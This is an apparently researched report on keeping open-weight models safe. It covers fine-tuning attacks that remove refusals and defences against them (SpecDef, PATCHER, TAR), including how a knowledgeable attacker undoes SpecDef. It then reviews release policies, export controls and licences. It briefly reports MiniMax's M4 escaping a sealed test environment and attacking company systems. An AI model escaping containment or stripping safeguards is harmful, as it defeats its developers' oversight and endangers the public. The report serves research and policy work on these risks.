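Domenic Rosati later worked with another team on a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's data, described in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The defence relies on a standard result about training. If a number L limits how sharply the slope of the error can change as the weights change, the largest safe learning rate is about 1/L, and the number of steps that basic training needs grows with L². A developer who can make L enormous without changing the model's answers can force an attacker to use steps too small to have any effect.

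A toy model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose the output is y = a · b · x, with a and b both equal to 1. Multiplying a by 10,000 and dividing b by 10,000 leaves every output the same. Before this change, a training step that added 0.0001 to b would have raised the output by 0.01%. Now the same step doubles the output, so training steps of the usual size destabilize the model.

In a real network, the weights form large matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Together they are called its spectrum, so these defences are known as spectral methods. Rosati and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large singular value forces L to be large. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Preparing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b,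 a 20-billion-parameter model, took under 15 seconds.

In their main tests, they multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. With a multiplier of 10,000, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model broke down within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology at all five learning rates tested. Protecting refusals was harder, and only a multiplier of a million made every attack break down. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on ordinary tests changed by at most about one point.

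They gave earlier defences the same biology test, counting the training steps until the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. At the four higher learning rates, an undefended model reached 60% in 10 to 30 steps, a RepNoise model in 30 to 40 and a TAR model in 66 to 126. At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model had withstood thousands of steps in their own tests, but at the highest rate it reached 60% in only about 126. The number of steps a defence survives means little unless we also know the learning rate and data used.

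SpecDef has two drawbacks that probably rule it out for most releases. It blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that many people download open weights for. And it doesn't hold against a knowledgeable attacker. Rosati and colleagues proved that someone who makes the model about k times larger can reduce its largest singular value from M to

M^(1/k)

Tripling the size would therefore bring a singular value of a million down to 100, low enough for training to work again in many cases. In a test on a small model with every layer protected, undoing multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters. The developer can raise the multiplier tenfold with almost no effort, but the attacker then needs only modestly more parameters to undo it. The paper also acknowledges that SpecDef does nothing to hide its changes, so an attacker who finds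 them may have an even easier way to reverse them.

The proof applies to SpecDef and to a broad class of other defences that work by slowing training down. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can help prevent people from removing safeguards by accident, but can't provide security against a capable and determined attacker. To guard against accidental removal, SpecDef would need a way to block harmful training while allowing other training, which they leave to future work.

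### Longer simulated attacks

TAR has to simulate a fresh attack for every update to the model, which makes long attacks too expensive. In June 2026, a team mainly from Tsinghua University published a cheaper approach called PATCHER in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates one attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights:

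δ = θ(attacked) − θ

The developer then trains the model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without this change, minimising

w · L(θ + δ) + (1 − w) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error in producing safe replies to harmful requests, and w, set to 0.5, balances the two goals. The whole process repeats 15 times, with a new attack each time. The team's mathematical analysis suggests that a larger gap between the length of the simulated attack and that of the real one makes the defence's updates less accurate. Reusing the same δ for a while adds only a small further error.

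The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The attack lasted 2,000 steps and used 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The tests then measured how often the model gave fully harmful answers to three sets of requests.

| Harmful answers after the attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
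| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER reduced harmful answers by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with ordinary refusal training, the next best method. The model still learned the mathematics about as well as before. The team also reports good results on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. TAR's poor result is weak evidence about how well it can work at its best, because a competing team tested its own version of TAR on a much smaller model.

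PATCHER's advantage was largest when the attack data came from the same collection as the simulated attacks. With harmful examples from a different collection, the rate on AdvBench was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary refusal training. The defence also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but lengthening it further added little. The team suspect that when the real attacker uses different data, a longer simulation only goes further in the wrong direction. If so, more computing power alone won't fix the problem, and developers will need much more varied simulated attacks.

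Training a model to resist retraining adds a moderate amount of training time. In one comparison, ordinary refusal training took one hour, TAR took 2.5 hours, and PATCHER took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attack and defence ran at the same time on separate chips.

### The attacker each defence is built for

Each of these defences works best against a particular kind of attacker.

| Method | Steps | Data | Learning rate |
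|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models | 16 simulated, up to 1,000 tested | One harmful task, known in advance | The attacker searches for the best one |
| TAR (biology) | 64 simulated, 500 tested | Hazardous text, including one set unseen in training | Two simulated, weaker at a lower one |
| RepNoise | None simulated, tested with up to 10,000 examples | Must resemble the developer's examples | Three tested, fails at higher ones |
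| SpecDef | None simulated, usually breaks down within a few dozen | Any | Any in the usual range, if the attacker doesn't rebuild the model |
| PATCHER | 300 simulated, 2,000 tested | Works best when it resembles the developer's examples | The same in the simulation and the main test |

The developer has to guess these things before release because the attacker decides them afterwards. This matters less when the harm would be accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't searching for settings that break the safeguard, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker could still keep the company's model safe. Even then, repeated training might weaken the defence. After Rosati and colleagues trained a RepNoise model on one harmless task, a later attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training.

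It is also unclear whether these methods would work on much larger models. The largest model in any of these experiments had 20 billion parameters, a small fraction of Ergo's size. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end chips to train their 8-billion-parameter model and list the cost of training larger ones as an obstacle.

Unlike filtering, these methods don't require pretraining a model. A redistributor or a well-meaning modifier could apply one to a downloaded model and publish the result. But this would protect only that version, and anyone could still download the unprotected original. Only the developer can add the protection before an unprotected copy is released. Even that does little if another developer releases an equally capable model without it, a problem Henderson and colleagues pointed out for restricted access as well.

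## The case for control at the moment of release

A determined user can undo most safeguards that a developer trains into a model, and the developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. Some researchers and companies therefore treat the decision to release as the only firm constraint. On this view, a developer should assume that someone will remove every safeguard, and should release the weights only if the risk would still be acceptable.

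Open release changes what the developer has to measure. Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often their model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal rates describe only the released version, while attackers can train the model to stop refusing or to be better at causing harm.

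### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company took the role of an attacker, using the larger of the model's two versions, gpt-oss-120b. They imagined someone with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They called what this attacker would do "malicious fine-tuning".

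OpenAI's team first gave gpt-oss a further round of training, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser to help it, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but the team left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

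OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For the first question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For the second, it compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

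Fine-tuning improved the model's performance in biology a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

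The fine-tuned gpt-oss model was generally the best of the open models in biology, but its lead was mostly small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on a second and indistinguishable from all three of the other open models on a third. It was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work. On most tests, an existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss without fine-tuning or a browser.

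Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. Its score on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Most of the model's failures were general, such as using its time poorly or stopping too soon, so more training in security didn't fix them.

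OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The test probably understates what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that they didn't put back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. Leaving out those texts may not matter much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

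The comparison with other open models probably errs in the opposite direction. The team did not fine-tune the three other models, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

A worst-case estimate also goes out of date, because the weights stay the same while attackers get better data, tools and training methods. Open models have also improved a great deal since OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, whereas gpt-oss couldn't get through a simulated network without hints. The tests differ, so the scores aren't comparable, but a developer who repeated the study on a leading open model today would be starting with a model much better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar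 pace.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

OpenAI's test informed a decision about one release, whereas DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 sets a procedure for all the company's future models. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI. ChinaTechNews gives large-scale persuasion and deception as examples of manipulation, and autonomous self-replication and self-improvement as examples of loss of control.

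In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that release channel reduce the risk enough, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The second question matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026).

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each area of risk. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

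| Tier | Capability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, committee approval |

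A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after mitigation. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that still work after release. That should favour measures that affect the weights, such as data filtering, over filters that run on DeepSeek's own servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

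DeepSeek requires tests without server-side guardrails in every tier, but these tests are weaker than OpenAI's. They show how the model behaves as downloaded, with its trained refusals still in place. OpenAI also removed the refusals and then trained the model to be more dangerous. If DeepSeek only switches off the guardrails, it could underestimate the risk of a model that refuses reliably but has a lot of dangerous knowledge.

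The committee that approves DeepSeek's L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the company may also invite outside experts when necessary. So most or all of the people who decide whether a release is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it. DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of the teams that manage releases. Concordia AI's fee for evaluating V4 Pro was agreed in advance and did not depend on its findings.

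Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. With each release, the company promises to publish a model card that summarises the test results and explains why it released the model. But it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews points out that it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. 刘 doubts more generally whether AI companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

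Withholding weights also has drawbacks. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow organisations to keep their data on their own machines. Defenders can adapt an open model to protect their own systems without depending on a single provider. If DeepSeek holds back an L3 model, users lose these benefits and have to use its hosted service or an older model.

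### How small steps can add up

If developers decide whether to release a model by comparing it with existing open models, the acceptable level of danger can keep rising, because each release can raise the baseline for judging the next one.

Suppose experts could score how much a model helps with cyberattacks from 0 to 100, and that the harm becomes unacceptable at 70. The strongest open model scores 50. Developers regard a release as safe if it beats the strongest open model by no more than three points, which is about the smallest lead that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's biology tests. If each new release uses the full allowance, the strongest open model after n releases scores

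bₙ = 50 + 3n

The sixth release brings the score to 68 and the seventh to 71. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added very little, and nobody decided that a model scoring 71 should be public. The score rises faster when there are several developers, because each can use the others' releases as its baseline.

Wallace and colleagues consider the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, but advise developers to look at the absolute risk as well. They warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release is a big improvement.

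DeepSeek's tiers compare a model with the strongest open and closed models. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open model, so releasing it can't raise the baseline. But the boundaries between the tiers move when other companies release models. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50, the best closed model scores 65, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 58. DeepSeek's model is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a less cautious rival then publishes a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs neither. Similarly, if the best closed model improves from 65 to 75, a DeepSeek model that scores 68 moves from L3 to L2. In both cases, DeepSeek can publish its model more easily even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

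Developers can counter the ratchet by setting a limit on the total. The increases from individual releases add up to the difference between the latest baseline and the original one:

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (bₙ − bₙ₋₁) = bₙ − b₀

In the example, the total is 21 points after seven releases. A rule that allowed at most 15 points above the original baseline would have stopped the sixth release, even though that release added only three points.

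Both companies have something like this. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't depend on what other open models can do, and DeepSeek's red lines are meant to work the same way for L2 and L3 models. 智东西 reports that DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. Without a numerical limit, though, the committee has to decide when the total has become too large, and it could repeat the earlier mistake of looking only at the latest small step.

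A fixed limit works well against a developer's own small steps, but it's much less useful when a rival has already gone past the limit. If a model that scores 75 is public, refusing to publish one that scores 74 prevents little harm, which is why supporters of openness often bring up marginal risk. Refusing may still prevent some harm, though. Wallace and colleagues note that models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they make things up. A model that scores 74 and runs on a cheap computer could reach many attackers who can't afford to run the one that scores 75.

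A company can avoid increasing the risk itself, but it can't stop other companies from doing so. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. One company could release a model after hardly any testing, even if another would consider it too dangerous. They criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

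### Releasing in stages

A staged release is a middle option between publishing the weights immediately and never publishing them. The developer gives access to more people at each stage and publishes the weights last. For example, it might start with its own staff and hired testers, then open a hosted service to the public, then give the weights to a few vetted organisations, and finally let anyone download them. Until it hands over the weights, it can withdraw the model or add protections if something goes wrong.

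Moonshot used a simple version of this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering the model through its own services for 12 days before publishing the weights. That is probably long enough to notice an obvious fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but unlikely to be long enough for outside experts to work out what a well-funded attacker could train the model to do.

A longer hosted stage wouldn't fully solve this problem, because users of a hosted service can't change the weights and often see the model only through filters. They can show how it behaves in ordinary use and which tricks get past its refusals, but not how dangerous it would be after malicious fine-tuning. To find that out, the developer needs to repeat something like OpenAI's test or let vetted researchers fine-tune the model before everyone else can.

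Developers can also release some capabilities publicly and limit others to approved users. MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, found that its new model M4 could break published encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses, and could escape from a sealed test environment and attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and will provide them only to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. This restriction will be harder to undo if MiniMax kept the relevant material out of the public version's training than if it only trained that version to refuse.

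Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights openly only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They argue that the lack of any catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, since models are improving quickly and nobody can recall the weights after a catastrophe. It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough, because no test can prove that a future attacker won't find a better way to train the model. A very strict version of the rule would therefore block every capable release.

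Another weakness of staging is that the weights can get out before the developer chooses to release them, and control at the moment of release then no longer works. Each additional organisation that receives the weights is another place from which someone could leak or steal them, as happened when Meta gave Llama only to approved users. For this reason, DeepSeek's policy includes security measures against theft and unauthorised release.

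Even for L2 models, DeepSeek requires itself only to consider a staged release. A firmer rule might set a minimum period for each stage and state what the developer must learn before moving on. Otherwise a company can call a short marketing delay a staged release.

### States as gatekeepers

A government can apply the same release rule to every developer in its territory. This would deal with part of the ratchet problem, because a careful company would no longer have to compete with a careless domestic one.

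China's government matters most here, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open source, but also for security and better measures against loss of control. Webster reads this as a sign that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security.

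Open models benefit China considerably. Webster mentions that they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut American companies' prices. Chinese developers are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve all their users while training new models, so it helps if other people run the models on their own hardware.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for the government to intervene than open models helping dissidents to organise. Many observers expect the latter to prompt intervention, but he thinks this is unlikely because the state already monitors the platforms that people would need to reach a large audience, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

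In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could give it a formal way to restrict AI models. In her Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that the surprise proposal made foreign users worry about losing access. She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. Releases have continued since. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after her column appeared, and TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had opened a new Qwen4 model.

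A government could use export controls for purposes other than safety, such as keeping a technological lead or putting pressure on another country. It might then allow a dangerous release that served its interests or block a harmless one that didn't. A developer would learn little about whether its model is safe to publish from an export licence granted on those grounds.

The United States has strict powers over some transfers of AI models, but those powers have a large gap for open weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all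 customers worldwide.

American export rules generally exempt public technology and software that anyone may redistribute, which includes openly published weights. A company may therefore need a licence to let one foreign customer use a closed model on its servers, where it can monitor the customer and end access at any time. Yet once it has published a model's weights, it needs no licence for further downloads, even though it can't monitor the users or withdraw the model.

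The exemption makes sense because requiring a licence for something anyone can already download would protect nothing. But it also means these rules do little to control open weights unless the government acts before publication. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Proposals in Congress would add a more direct check by letting the government block dangerous models.

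Even a strict national rule covers only that country's developers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese companies built their early models on Meta's Llama, and many American companies now build on Chinese models. If the United States stopped its own open releases, American modifiers could still download Chinese models. If China stopped as well, those modifiers would be limited to models they had already downloaded and any released by developers in other countries.

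## The case for binding modifiers by licence

Once weights are public, export controls lose most of their effect and licences start to matter. A licence is the developer's permission to use, copy and change a model. The developer can attach conditions to it, which could include a rule about how people may train the model further.

### How the terms reach a stranger

Suppose Ana fine-tunes Meta's Llama 4 and publishes the result, and Tom downloads her version and trains it further. Tom has never dealt with Meta, but Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has provisions meant to bind him.

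The licence first allows anyone who accepts its terms to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model for free. Ana accepts by clicking a button or by using the weights.

Her permission depends on following an acceptable-use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines such a policy as one that sets out how people can and can't use a developer's model. Meta's policy forbids malware, fraud and weapons development, among many other things.

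When Ana publishes her version, she must display the words "Built with Llama", start the model's name with "Llama" and include a copy of the licence. Tom therefore receives the same terms, and he accepts them by using her model. If either of them breaks the terms, Meta may end its agreement with that person, who must then delete the Llama files and stop using them.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, require more of Ana. She must write the use restrictions into her own agreement with Tom "as an enforceable provision", so she, as well as Google, might have a claim against him if he breaks them. The terms also cover more kinds of derivative, including a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. If Google ends the agreement, Ana has to delete her derivatives too. Google also reserves a right to restrict use remotely, though that could work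 only on a hosted service.

### Rules on use and rules on training

These licences regulate how people use a model much more than how they change it. Meta, for example, lets developers fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the use policy.

The OpenRAIL licences take a similar approach. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions. It treats fine-tuning as a use, so fine-tuning for a forbidden purpose breaks the licence, but it has no separate rule against weakening a safeguard.

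Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which seems to cover training a model to stop refusing. But the clause is in a list of ways to violate the law or other people's rights, so a modifier could argue that removing refusals on their own computer does neither. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally causing a derivative model to violate the policy.

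The clearest rule on modification is in NVIDIA's Open Model License, last changed in October 2025. A user's rights end automatically if they disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital could therefore replace a general refusal to discuss drug doses with a safeguard suited to doctors. The rule applies to the finished model and lets the modifier choose the training method. However, it may not bind people who later use a modified model. NVIDIA requires a copy of the licence to go with the original model, but lets modifiers offer their derivatives under different terms if they follow the licence themselves.

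NVIDIA's newer Open Model Agreement (2026) leaves out both the guardrail clause and the use restrictions. The Apache and MIT licences never had either. The MIT licence grants the rights to use, copy, modify and sell "without limitation". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contrasts this wording with a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

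| Licence | Forbidden uses | What must go with a derivative | Rule on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Long list | Copy of the licence, "Llama" in the name | Forbidden by the use policy |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Long list | Copy of the terms, use restrictions that bind the recipient | Forbids getting around safety filters |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Shorter list | Use restrictions that bind the recipient | None |
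| NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA's separate ethics terms | Modifier may choose different terms | Rights end unless a similar safeguard replaces the old one |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | None | Copy of the licence and notices | None |
| Apache and MIT | None | Licence text and notices | None |

None of these licences has a rule on how modifiers may train. But developers can write terms about training when their business depends on it. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted people from using the models or their outputs to train another AI model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, provided the new model has "Llama" in its name. NVIDIA's Community Model License still requires written approval for using NVIDIA's models to improve a rival model.

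A developer could write a safety term in the same style, for example by forbidding modifiers to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning. That rule would be easier to write than to check, because the weights don't show which signals a trainer rewarded. By contrast, anyone can test whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests by sending it some. The licence would have to make modifiers keep training records and show them on request. A company might agree to that, but someone who uploads models under a pseudonym has little reason to.

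### What happens to the terms on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues studied how licences change as people build on each other's models. They collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, including the licence label on each page and any parent model that the uploader had named. This gave them 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative for which they could compare licences. They then calculated

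mutation rate = pairs with different licences / all pairs

The result was 14.98%, or about 48,000 pairs.

The licence changes mostly went in one direction. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the researchers checked which one more often replaced the other. A single ranking fitted to these results accounted for 132 of 140 pairings and 84% of all individual changes. The ranking started with the licences that derivatives tended to move away from. Gemma's terms came first, followed by two Llama licences and two from the OpenRAIL family. Gemma derivatives with a different label were most often labelled Apache or MIT. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of legal action.

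A different licence label doesn't prove a breach. The MIT licence lets people add their own terms, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page offers Zhipu's MIT-licensed model under NVIDIA's agreement while still listing the MIT licence. Someone might also label a Gemma derivative "Apache" to describe their own changes, and include Google's terms in a file. But Tom, who probably looks only at the label, will think he can do whatever he likes with the model. The study also depends on uploaders naming the parent model, and those who want to hide a model's origin presumably don't.

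Even a modest rate of change adds up over several generations. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face has five generations, so four links separate the first from the last. If every link had the average rate and the links were independent, the share of such chains that kept the original label throughout would be

(1 − 0.1498)⁴ ≈ 0.52

Real chains won't follow this exactly, because some licences change much more often than others. Documentation also gets thinner down the chain. On average, a parent's description is about twice as long as its derivative's, and around 30% of derivatives have text marked as automatically generated.

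Most downloads involve no use restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It used Hugging Face's internal logs, counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For 2,875 of the most popular models, trained and paid annotators also recorded details that the site's data often lacked.

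In 2025, models with an acceptable-use policy received 9.7% of downloads, down from 14.5% in 2023. Models under open-use licences received 55.1%, and those that only required attribution received 3.0%. Models with no documented licence received 31.2%, compared with 17.3% in the years up to 2022. Users therefore downloaded models whose terms they couldn't easily find about three times as often as models with a list of forbidden uses.

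Some developers gate their models, requiring users to accept conditions and sometimes give their details before downloading. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, so few users had to agree to anything first. Gating gives the developer much better evidence that someone accepted the terms, but it doesn't help once a redistributor has uploaded an ungated copy.

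### Who could sue, and for what

A licence can work as a contract, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta could sue Ana in California, where its licence requires all disputes to be heard. Someone harmed by Ana's model isn't a party to the licence, so they couldn't sue her under it, although they might have a claim under other laws. Meta can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so it asks the public to report violations. Meta may also have little to gain from suing, because Llama is free and it would be hard to show that Ana's breach cost Meta much money.

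Tom is harder to bind. If Ana left out Meta's terms, he can say that he never agreed to them. Copyright would avoid this problem because it applies to everyone who copies a protected work, whether or not they have seen a licence. Two American cases about ordinary software show how much could depend on copyright.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company used a hobbyist's model-railway software without the notices its open licence required. A federal appeals court held that breaking such conditions could infringe copyright, even though the software was free. The ruling matters because a copyright owner can ask a court to order someone to stop without first proving a large financial loss.

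*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) set a limit on this. The federal appeals court that covers California decided that players who broke a rule against using bots in the game *World of Warcraft* had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright, because the rule didn't concern copying, changing or distributing the game. A ban on using Llama for fraud is much like the rule against bots, but a ban on weakening a model's safeguards concerns changing the work, which is closer to what copyright covers. If copyright protects weights, then, a developer may have a stronger claim against someone who breaks a rule about retraining than against someone who misuses the model.

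Whether copyright protects weights is disputed. American law requires a human author. Developers make many choices about data and design that could count as creative, but an optimisation program calculates the weights, and nobody decides what any particular weight should be. Developers have claimed copyright anyway. In 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to get GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a tool for downloading the leaked Llama weights. Such a notice can work without a court ruling on the copyright claim. A developer that has published its weights can't rely on trade-secret law instead.

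Even a solid legal claim is of little use against an anonymous modifier. Longpre and colleagues found that models from individual users with no listed organisation received 38.7% of downloads in 2025. Many of these people are easy to identify, but someone who wants to hide can use a pseudonym. The developer would first need a court to order the host to disclose whatever it knows about the account, and the person might live in another country or have no money. Winning would also do little to contain the model, because other people could have downloaded it by then and the developer cannot check that they have deleted their copies. Someone planning a serious crime already risks worse legal consequences than those for breaching Meta's licence.

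### Companies with lawyers

Companies have reasons to comply. They have reputations and assets to protect, and their customers and investors may ask about licences. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licence and use policy for models it offers to customers, including several Llama models, and makes the customers responsible for following them. NVIDIA called its version of Llama 3.1 "Llama-3.1-Nemotron", as Meta's naming rule requires. Its page for *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a set of safety filters, lists the Llama 2 licence alongside NVIDIA's own. Smaller modifiers sometimes comply too. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* states that Bode follows Meta's use policy because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

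These examples show companies passing on terms and using the right names, which is easy to do and easy for outsiders to check. They are weaker evidence that companies obey rules that are burdensome or hard to observe. Companies still matter a lot here because one company may serve a model to millions of people.

Licences are probably most useful against the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do to safeguards. A company would usually want to know about such damage, and a licence could require it to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and repair anything that got worse. NVIDIA's guardrail clause came fairly close to this, although it didn't require tests. Such a term would be worth having even though it wouldn't stop people who remove safeguards on purpose.

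### Developers are dropping the restrictions

Large American developers have recently moved towards permissive licences. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache, which the company said would let people build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". A separate *Gemma 4* post from Google attributed the change to developers' feedback. By then, people had made more than 100,000 variants of earlier Gemma models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache instead of a Llama licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

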